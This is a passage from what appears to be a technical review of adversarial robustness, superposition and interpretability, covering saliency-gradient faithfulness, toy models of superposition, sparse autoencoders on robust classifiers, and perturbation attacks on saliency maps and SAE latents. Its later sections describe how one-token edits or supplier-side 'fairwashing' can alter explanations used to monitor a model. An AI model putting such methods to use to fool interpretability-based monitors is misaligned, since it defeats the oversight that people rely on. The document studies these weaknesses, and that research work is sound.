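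In another test, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images, so they knew which pixels should matter. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This is better evidence that robust training removes irrelevant sensitivity, since it doesn't depend on what a gradient looks like.

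### Whether a readable gradient is a faithful one

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a serious objection to interpreting class-score gradients at all. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score leaves all probabilities, predictions and loss values unchanged. But it also adds $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything, to each score's gradient. A saliency map could therefore show a clear picture of a dog that has no bearing on the prediction.

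For the matrix $A$, the two score gradients are $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$. Adding a function with gradient $(-4, 0)$ to both scores changes the gradients to $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. The predictions stay the same, but the map for the second class no longer shows the first input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on the image classifier VGG19, with a slight modification that changes the attributions but not the final outputs.

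One reply is to use gradients that the added function can't affect. The difference between the two score gradients for $A$ is $(1, 5)$ both before and after the change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point about the gradients of the probabilities. The gradient of probability $p_i$ is

$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big),$$

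where $z_j$ are the scores, and any shared gradient cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. These gradients become very short when the network is confident, which makes them hard to compare across images. They don't remove every ambiguity either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks can have nearly the same loss values but very different loss gradients.

Jacobian regularisation also partly addresses this problem. Adding the same function to every class score leaves the predictions unchanged, and the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is smallest when the added function makes the score gradients sum to zero. For $A$, this gives gradients of $(-0.5, -2.5)$ and $(0.5, 2.5)$, and the squared norm falls from 50 to 13. A network that fully minimised the penalty would have no arbitrary shared gradient at its training inputs, and each class's map would show how that class differs from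 the average. However, a lower penalty does not necessarily mean a more robust network, since the penalty for $A$ could fall by almost three quarters without any change in predictions. Some of the reduction that Hoffman and colleagues measured may have come from removing a shared gradient, but the improved robustness to attack shows that not all of it did.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every experiment. The two-class networks of Serrurier and colleagues output a single score whose sign is the prediction, so adding a function to that score could change the prediction. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju define their classifier's outputs as probabilities, which stay the same when one function is added to every class's score.

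Score gradients often look meaningful even though nothing in the loss requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because a classifier's scores also act as a rough, implicit model of what each class looks like. A score's gradient would then show how to make an image more typical of its class, including in ways that don't help to tell the class from others. They tested this by training a CIFAR-100 network with an extra loss that improves the implicit model. Its gradients became clearer and more explanatory, but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Worsening the implicit model had the opposite effect on the gradients. They recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy when testing a saliency map by deleting pixels, because a change in one score may reflect only the implicit model.

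In a later account, Srinivas and colleagues argue instead that a robust network's gradient follows only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes, while a model of the whole image would also respond to an irrelevant background. The experiment with the letter "A" supports this later account, because the robust network largely ignored noise on the letter. Similarity to a diffusion model's gradient can't show which account is right, because a diffusion model learns the background too.

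## Does robust training change how features are stored inside a network?

The saliency maps in the previous section show that robust training can change which parts of an image a network responds to, but they don't show how the network stores that information. If robust training also reduced superposition, activations would probably become easier to interpret, because fewer features would share each direction. Experiments on toy models mostly support the idea that robust training reduces superposition, while results on image classifiers conflict.

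### A model with known features

Measuring superposition directly requires knowing what the features are. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a toy model whose input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ hidden units, $h = Wx$, and the transpose of the same matrix reads the features back:

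$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat x$ and $x$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$. One unit of feature $j$ adds this amount to the readout of feature $i$, so the off-diagonal entries are the interference. A negative bias $b$ lets the ReLU remove small amounts of interference.

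Each column of $W$ has a length of about 1 if the network has learned the corresponding feature and about 0 if it ignores it. The squared Frobenius norm of $W$ is therefore roughly the number of learned features, and $\|W\|_F^2/m$ is the number of learned features per dimension. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

Many small overlaps between features can add up to a large weakness. Suppose one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 99 others. Changing one of those by 0.1 moves the first feature's readout by only 0.01. But a perturbation of total length 0.1, spread evenly over all 99, can move it by 0.0995, almost as much as changing the feature itself by 0.1. Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference because they activate few features at once.

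Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks from the weight matrix $W$ because the ReLU outputs in very sparse models were off about 99% of the time and gave no gradient to attack with. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

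### What a limit on the spectral norm implies

The results in this subsection are derivations from the model's formula, not experimental findings. The squared Frobenius norm of $W$ is the sum of its squared singular values. At most $m$ of these are nonzero, and none exceeds the largest, which is the spectral norm of $W^\top W$. Therefore

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m} \;\le\; \|W^\top W\|.$$

If the spectral norm of $W$ is at most 1, the spectral norm of $W^\top W$ is also at most 1, and the model can have at most one feature per dimension, which by this measure means it has no superposition. If a model stores 100 features of unit length in 20 dimensions, it has five features per dimension, so $\|W^\top W\|$ must be at least 5.

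The Lipschitz constant of the whole model can be smaller than $\|W^\top W\|$, because the ReLU may prevent some outputs from being on together. Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$. Then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has spectral norm 2. With zero bias, the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and only one of them can be positive at a time. The Jacobian therefore has only one nonzero row, of length $\sqrt2$, and the model's Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

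In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out that $W^\top W$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the smaller matrix $WW^\top$, so the norm of $W^\top W$ is easy to find when the feature directions form a regular shape. They give a norm of 2 for an opposed pair and 3/2 for three directions arranged as a triangle. The table adds the Lipschitz constant of the ReLU model with zero bias.

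| Arrangement of unit-length features | Features per dimension | $\lVert W^\top W\rVert$ | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle in two dimensions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Opposed pair in one dimension | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Pentagon in two dimensions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.13 |

The opposed pair packs features more densely than the triangle but is slightly less sensitive. Superposition still unavoidably increases sensitivity. Whenever output $i$ is on, the Jacobian contains row $i$ of $W^\top W$. For $n$ unit-length features in $m$ dimensions, the average squared length of these rows is at least $n/m$, so at least one row has length at least $\sqrt{n/m}$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at least $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ if that row's output is on for some input.

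A network could meet a limit on $W$ by shortening the feature directions without separating them. Multiplying the triangle's three directions by $\sqrt{2/3}$ lowers both the spectral norm and the number of features per dimension to 1, but the directions are still 120 degrees apart. Each readout now returns only two-thirds of its feature. A later layer could multiply the readouts by 1.5 to restore them, but this would also bring the Lipschitz constant back to 1.5. The limit forces a tradeoff between storing many features and reading them back at full strength only if it covers the whole path from input to readout.

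### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis used the toy model to test cause and effect in both directions. They trained models with 100 features and 20 hidden units at 30 levels of sparsity, since sparser features lead to more superposition. Their formula for features per dimension divides by the number of features, but their description only makes sense if they divided by the number of hidden units. They then added a little noise so that some outputs would be on, and attacked each model with a single gradient step.

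Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposed pairs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same amount of superposition. The Lipschitz constants in the table may explain this, because they also dip at the opposed pair. The match is only suggestive, since the experiment measured average error under attack, not the worst-case slope.

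Changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the model. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active outputs give an attack fewer ways to succeed. Their second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the sparsity fixed and training new models on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and in a pair of models they examined closely, the average interference was about half as large in the robust one. The remaining features kept a similar geometric arrangement.

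Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried the same thing in 2022. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but they had to increase the attack size to 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

These experiments establish cause and effect in the toy model, where the result is not very surprising. The model has to reproduce each feature at its original size, so overlap is the main way its outputs can become more sensitive than necessary. A deep classifier can be sensitive for other reasons, such as greatly amplifying a faint pattern.

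### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) moved from reconstruction to classification in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (earlier titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct class after any perturbation, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct class.

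Their network compresses the evidence into $m$ hidden units with a matrix $W_e$ and then computes the score for class $c$ as $w_c^\top h$. The perturbation of a given length that most raises class $t$ relative to class $s$ points along

$$W_e^\top(w_t - w_s).$$

The attack direction is the difference between the rows of the network's Jacobian for classes $t$ and $s$. The trained networks wrote the evidence for each class $c$ into the hidden layer along nearly the same direction $w_c$ that they used to read it out. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$. If all the directions were perpendicular, it would change only the evidence for $s$ and $t$.

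One of their examples shows why the arrangement matters. Two networks both store classes 1 and 2 along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but one stores class 3 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the other along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The best attack for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions $(-1, 1, 0)$ in the first network and $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ in the second, where it also suppresses evidence for the unrelated third class. An attack of length 1 changes the gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 by 1.41 in the first network and by 2 in the second. Both networks have 1.5 features per dimension and the same value of $\|W^\top W\|$, which is 2, so a certificate based only on the margin and this norm would give them the same radius at equal margins.

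Stevinson and colleagues used repeated gradient steps to find attacks, which closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But neither this agreement nor, as Shi and colleagues note in their survey, the attack formula alone shows that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula gives the steepest direction of any linear classifier, whether or not its features overlap.

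Stevinson and colleagues obtained the better evidence by varying the amount of superposition. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they added classes without widening the hidden layer, accuracy under attack fell steeply, as the table shows.

| Hidden units | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
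|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, so some of the fall may not be due to overlap. The differences between the two rows show that the ratio of classes to hidden units isn't the only factor.

The same geometry can explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement differed between networks, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical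 arrangements, and 98% transferred.

### A test in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then placed a narrow layer before the final class scores of vision transformers and treated each class's readout direction as a feature. For every successful attack, they compared how far the perturbation pushed towards each class with the push predicted from the overlaps between readout directions. They excluded the original class and the class the attack produced, because these would match by construction. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Overlap between readout directions accounts for much of an attack's structure when the layer is very narrow.

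It doesn't seem to account for whether an attack succeeds. The attacks in the next table could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

| Units in the narrow layer, for 10 classes | Average overlap | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with the width of the layer, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Stevinson and colleagues use this to argue that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity. But the results also count against superposition in this layer as the main cause, because the average overlap fell by four-fifths and the networks remained about as easy to fool. Accuracy under attack fell from 20% to 15% of clean accuracy. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but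 the experiment didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect it to dominate where capacity is limited.

They also found that weight decay can have a similar effect to a narrow layer. When they increased it in networks without a narrow layer, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore crowd features into fewer dimensions. A spectral-norm penalty might do the opposite, since it flattened the spectrum of weight matrices in Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, but the superposition experiments didn't test one.

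### Which features adversarial training drops

Gorton and Lewis showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy model but only sketched a possible reason. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that the model loses its non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The term comes from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiment with relabelled images Casper used as evidence.

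Elimadi used a toy model of the same size and counted a feature as dropped if its column in $W$ was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. The paper reports that both kinds of model drop most features at 0.7 and below and keep them all at 0.98 and above. The effect therefore exists for some data, but these tests do not show that it is general.

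In a second experiment, Elimadi labelled 30 of the 100 features robust and 70 non-robust before training. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while ordinary models dropped none at the two highest levels.

The data nearly guarantees this result, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, making the non-robust features 30 times weaker. Under a squared loss, failing to reproduce a feature that is 30 times weaker adds only 1/900 as much to the loss. At a sparsity of 0.88, the attack has a length of roughly 1 (a tenth of the average input length), which is about five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take. Training any model to withstand such attacks would encourage it to ignore features that small. Elimadi acknowledges that the construction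 only approximates the original idea, which depends on whether a pattern predicts a label and how easily an attacker can reverse it.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others than the kept ones did. This finding is harder to accept, because the paper's formula for interference uses $WW^\top$, which compares the 20 hidden units, instead of $W^\top W$, which compares the 100 features. Even the right matrix would leave a problem, because Elimadi normalised the weights before comparing them, and the direction of a column with almost no length means very little. The counts of dropped features don't depend on this formula, so these problems don't affect them.

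### Sparse autoencoders on robust image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used SAEs on ResNet18 networks, 18-layer image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Each SAE could use 8, 16 or 32 latents per input. With the same number of latents, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis argue that fewer overlapping features would make reconstruction easier, and they say they can't think of another change that would lower the error.

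Robust training might also make a network's activations vary along fewer directions. An SAE could then reconstruct them more easily even if the features had never overlapped. In the extreme case where all the activations lie on one line, an SAE needs at most two latents to reproduce them. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale, but their account doesn't rule out a reduction in the number of directions. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that untested alternatives limit what can be inferred about superposition from the reconstruction error.

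Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active latents rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a strong attack that takes many gradient steps, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. Attacks that work by switching on many interfering features would produce such an increase. The increase could also occur because attacked images produce unusual activations, which an SAE may describe poorly.

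Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They object that the squared norm of the weights changes whenever the weights are rescaled, and that it fails when applied to an SAE. They instead use how evenly a network spreads its activity over the SAE's latents. If latent $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total activation, the effective number of features is

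$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Five latents with equal shares give $F = 5$. Shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give about 2.83, because the two weaker latents count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then adversarially trained several kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10. The effective number of features did not always fall, as it should have if robustness always required less superposition. It typically rose on tasks with two classes, by up to double, and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. The change also depended on the network's width. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.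 In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to discard some. They can't explain several results that don't fit this account, in which mild adversarial training increased the number of features but stronger training reduced it.

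Their measure has its own weakness, because $F$ can change when no feature direction does. With two latents, shares of 90% and 10% give $F \approx 1.38$, and equal shares give $F = 2$. An increase may therefore mean that the network uses the same features more evenly. The number also depends on the SAE's size and training, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks that were analysed in the same way. (A measure of superposition based on the AGOP has a comparable problem, since it also responds to overall sensitivity.)

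The two sets of results for 18-layer ResNets may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition on ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and so leaves a network of the same size with less spare capacity. An SAE can also reconstruct a network's activations more accurately even when that network spreads its activity over more latents. Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle this.

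The gains in effective features also complicate the usual explanation that robust networks are easier to interpret because they store fewer features. If that were the only reason, the number should fall in every network. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks may instead replace obscure shortcuts with features closer to the ones people use, but they can't test this with their measure.

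### Superposition or non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that a classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people don't notice, and an attacker only has to reverse the faint ones. Under the superposition account, the cause is how the network stores its features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if its direction were perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlapped with them.

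A network can be fragile without any superposition. Suppose a pattern in the image has a value of 0.01 for one class and $-0.01$ for the other, and the network gives this pattern its own dimension. A perturbation of length 0.02 along the pattern then turns the evidence for one class into equally strong evidence for the other. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input is genuine evidence of the same kind, so the data contains no faint patterns to exploit, and the vulnerability comes from the compression. The two accounts describe different weaknesses, and a real network could have both.

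The relabelling experiment is the hardest result to explain by superposition alone. New networks were trained on wrongly labelled images that had been perturbed to fool a first network, and they learned to classify ordinary images. If the perturbations had only activated unrelated features that happened to overlap in the first network, the new networks would have learned nothing useful from them. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits.

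In the three-class example, the attack $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ lowers the evidence for the original class, raises it for the target class, and also changes it for the unrelated class. The original and target classes account for half of the attack's squared length. A new network could learn from that half, even though the first network's overlaps produced the rest. But in this toy network, the useful half is real evidence for the target class, so part of what Ilyas and colleagues claim holds even under this explanation.

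Shi and colleagues, who weigh most of this evidence, conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability. They consider it unsettled whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable, and how often superposition is the cause. Some vision transformers stayed easy to fool as the overlap between classes fell, which suggests that superposition is not the only cause.

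### From adversarial training to a certified bound

Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi, and Bereska and colleagues all made their networks robust through adversarial training, which doesn't guarantee a bound on sensitivity. None of them studied certifiably trained networks, so their results don't directly show what a Lipschitz constraint does to features.

An orthogonal layer, for which $W^\top W = I$, preserves the angle between any two directions $u$ and $v$ because $(Wu)\cdot(Wv) = u\cdot v$. It therefore can't make perpendicular features overlap or separate features that already overlap. In a network like LipNeXt, which learns square orthogonal matrices, any change in overlap would have to come from other operations, such as the activation functions and any layers that reduce the number of dimensions.

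A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't satisfy $W^\top W = I$. Its rows can still be made perpendicular, with $WW^\top = I$, but this doesn't prevent superposition. In the shortened triangle, for example, the two rows are perpendicular but the three columns overlap. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Chung and colleagues, the orthogonality penalty kept the units' weight vectors, which are rows, nearly perpendicular. Whether the features were also perpendicular depends on the columns and on which directions the network used as features. A direct test would be to train SAEs on certified and ordinary networks of similar size and accuracy, and compare the networks on more than one measure of superposition.

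## Do interpretability readings survive small perturbations?

Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders are functions of the input, so they can be highly sensitive to it even where the model's prediction is stable. If a one-word change to a prompt can greatly change the list of active latents, someone monitoring a model through that list may miss what the model is doing.

### Changing a saliency map but not the prediction

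Researchers already knew that small perturbations could disrupt saliency maps when Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map in advance. Given an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$ taken from a different image, they searched for a nearby image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2,$$

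where $h$ produces the map, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. In one example, a picture of a dog kept its classification but acquired the map of a cat. They attacked six explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on 100 images each. No classification changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001.

They traced the problem to curvature. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker can therefore turn the gradient by moving along the surface, and only a short move is needed if the surface bends sharply. For networks with softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most

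$$|\lambda_{\max}|\,d \;\le\; \beta C\,d,$$

provided the gradient doesn't become too short. Here $d$ is the distance along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends. ReLU is the limit of infinite $\beta$, where the surface has kinks and the bound is infinite.

A model with a small Lipschitz constant can still have gradients that change sharply under small perturbations. For example, $f(x)=\sin(1000x)/1000$ has constant 1, but between $x=0$ and $x\approx0.003$ its slope goes from 1 to $-1$, while its value is 0 at both ends. A certificate for a prediction therefore doesn't cover the saliency map used to explain it. Stable gradients require a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is 1,000 in this example. The error bound for attribution patching depends on the same kind of limit.

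As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the classifier unchanged but computed the map with softplus ($\beta$ around 1) in place of ReLU. This recovered the original maps and made the maps harder to attack directly. It takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. However, the map then describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction, so it may hide a real sensitivity, an objection Ross and Doshi-Velez had already raised to SmoothGrad.

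Whoever supplies the model can also manipulate its explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined on the surface where real data lie can be extended to the whole input space with any chosen derivatives perpendicular to that surface. A supplier could therefore change a model's saliency maps without changing its predictions on real data. Limiting curvature doesn't prevent this. The two-pixel classifier with weights $(1,7)$ from the section on penalties has the same gradient everywhere, so its saliency map is the same for every input, but the map still highlights a pixel that is always black.

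### Adversarial tests of sparse autoencoders

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether changing one token of a prompt could change its SAE latents. To say when such a change is an error, they assume that a true map $f_c$ from texts to concepts exists and is bi-Lipschitz:

$$L_1\,d(x,x') \;\le\; d_c\big(f_c(x),f_c(x')\big) \;\le\; L_2\,d(x,x').$$

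Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance counted in tokens, and $d_c$ is the distance between concepts. The change in meaning should therefore grow with the number of edits.

Both bounds in this assumption are questionable. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so if concept distances have a maximum, the upper bound holds automatically for a large enough $L_2$. The bound is informative only if $L_2$ is small, and the fact that inserting the word "not" can change a text's meaning so much suggests that it isn't. The lower bound fails for any two different wordings with exactly the same meaning. The attacks work without the assumption, but a change in the latents is an error only if the meaning stayed roughly the same.

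Li and colleagues designed some attacks to change the latents as much as possible and others to make them resemble those of a chosen, unrelated text. Within each kind, they either attacked the whole set of active latents or tried to switch a single latent on or off. They used a gradient-guided search to choose the one token to replace or append.

On Gemma-2-9B, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap between a prompt's active latents and those of an unrelated text. Changes meant only to disrupt the prompt's active latents reduced their overlap with the original set to between 20% and 30%. Attacks on single latents succeeded for over 60% of the latents selected, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch the latent off. These figures are averages over all the positions where the token could go, so an attacker who picks the best position would do better. The attacks consistently failed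 to switch on a prompt's least active latents, probably because many of them never activate on any text.

Ordinary rewording changed the readings less. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the active latents stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the individually tracked latents switched on or off. A monitor that relies on one strongly active latent is therefore safer against accidental changes than one that relies on the whole set of active latents, but neither is safe against an attacker.

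### Unstable latents or an unstable model

Latents can change because the model's activation moved a long way or because the SAE amplified a small movement. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes using probes, linear classifiers trained on the model's activations. Each probe detected one broad concept, such as whether a prompt was harmful, with at least 90% accuracy. After the attacks, the share of prompts in which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than 2 points in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the attacks leave the model's representation largely intact and that the SAE is fragile. The probe results support only a narrower claim, because each probe measures a single direction and the activation may have moved far along others. A better test would compare the size of the change in the activation with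 the size of the change in the latents.

Distance in activation space is an imperfect measure of how much a change affects the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing an early activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. SAE errors therefore tend to lie along directions the model is unusually sensitive to, and an SAE with a small reconstruction error can still misrepresent information that affects the model's predictions.

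### Why latents can vanish at the cutoff

A TopK SAE, the kind that Farnik and colleagues trained, keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores. Suppose $k=1$ and two latents have scores of 1.001 and 0.999. The encoder returns $(1.001, 0)$. If the scores swap, it returns $(0, 1.001)$. The scores have moved by less than 0.003, but the latents have moved by about 1.42, roughly 500 times as far. This ratio grows without bound as the two scores get closer, so the encoder has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its Jacobian doesn't capture these jumps, because it describes only changes that keep the same latents active.

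The cutoff is harmless as long as no latent crosses it, and the distance to a crossing is easy to compute. Each score is a linear function of the activation, $a_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$. Latent $i$ therefore stays ahead of latent $j$ under any change to the activation shorter than

$$\frac{a_i-a_j}{\|w_i-w_j\|}.$$

If this holds for every unselected latent $j$, latent $i$ stays selected. This is the classifier margin certificate, with latents in place of classes. It covers changes to the activation, so extending it to changes in the text would also require a bound on the layers before the SAE.

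In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that paraphrasing turns off are those near the cutoff. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when a text that activated it is paraphrased, so high sensitivity is good here, unlike elsewhere. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, they compared common latents, active on at least half of the inputs, with rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5%. As they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and $k$ from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones.

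Varying the two settings separately showed that $k$ was responsible.

| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, $k$ | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising $k$ also improved reconstruction, so someone who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would tend to pick one with less reliable rare latents. As $k$ grew, the share of examples with a gap of less than 0.01 between the last selected score and the next one rose from 10% to 54%. Latents closest to the cutoff disappeared under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest away. One latent ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. If the encoder's weight vectors had length 1 and were perpendicular, changing the activation by about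 0.016 would have been enough to remove it.

A latent can also disappear without a jump. The SAEs apply ReLU after the selection, and at large $k$ the lowest selected score is often negative. When it is, every latent with a positive score is selected, so a latent disappears only by shrinking smoothly to zero. Huang and colleagues also averaged activations over each text's tokens before measuring sensitivity, whereas researchers usually apply SAEs to one token at a time.

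The repair adds a training penalty for any latent that is active on the original text but whose score on the paraphrase doesn't exceed the scores just below the cutoff by a set margin. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely changed the reconstruction error. Widening the gap at the cutoff for all inputs instead quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity.

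The repair keeps the right latents above the cutoff more often but leaves the cutoff as crowded as before, so the encoder is still discontinuous. Part of the gain may come from latents that stay active too readily. Across the active set, the share of latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share also active on an unrelated paraphrase rose by almost as much. The repair's effect also depends on the model. It raised sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on a small Qwen model and slightly lowered it on Gemma-2-9B, where the cutoff was less crowded.

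### Sparse autoencoders with a Lipschitz bound

A different approach changes the problem the SAE learns to solve. For a fixed dictionary $D$, an ideal encoder would find the sparse code $h$ that best reconstructs the activation $x$. This code can be very sensitive to small changes in $x$ when two dictionary directions are nearly parallel. Suppose two directions of unit length are 0.01 apart. The best code is close to $(1,0)$ when the activation equals the first direction and close to $(0,1)$ when it equals the second. Moving the activation from the first to the second, a distance of 0.01, therefore moves the code by about 1.41.

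Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a simple encoder can't learn such a steep function and responds by leaving many latents permanently inactive. Their elastic-net SAE minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dh\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i|h_i|+\lambda_2\|h\|^2.$$

The middle term encourages sparsity, with a lower weight $w_i$ for latents that are often active. The last term penalises large codes and gives the Lipschitz bound. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two activations and $\Delta h$ the difference between their optimal codes. The conditions for a minimum imply

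$$\|D\Delta h\|^2+2\lambda_2\|\Delta h\|^2\le\|\Delta x\|\,\|D\Delta h\|.$$

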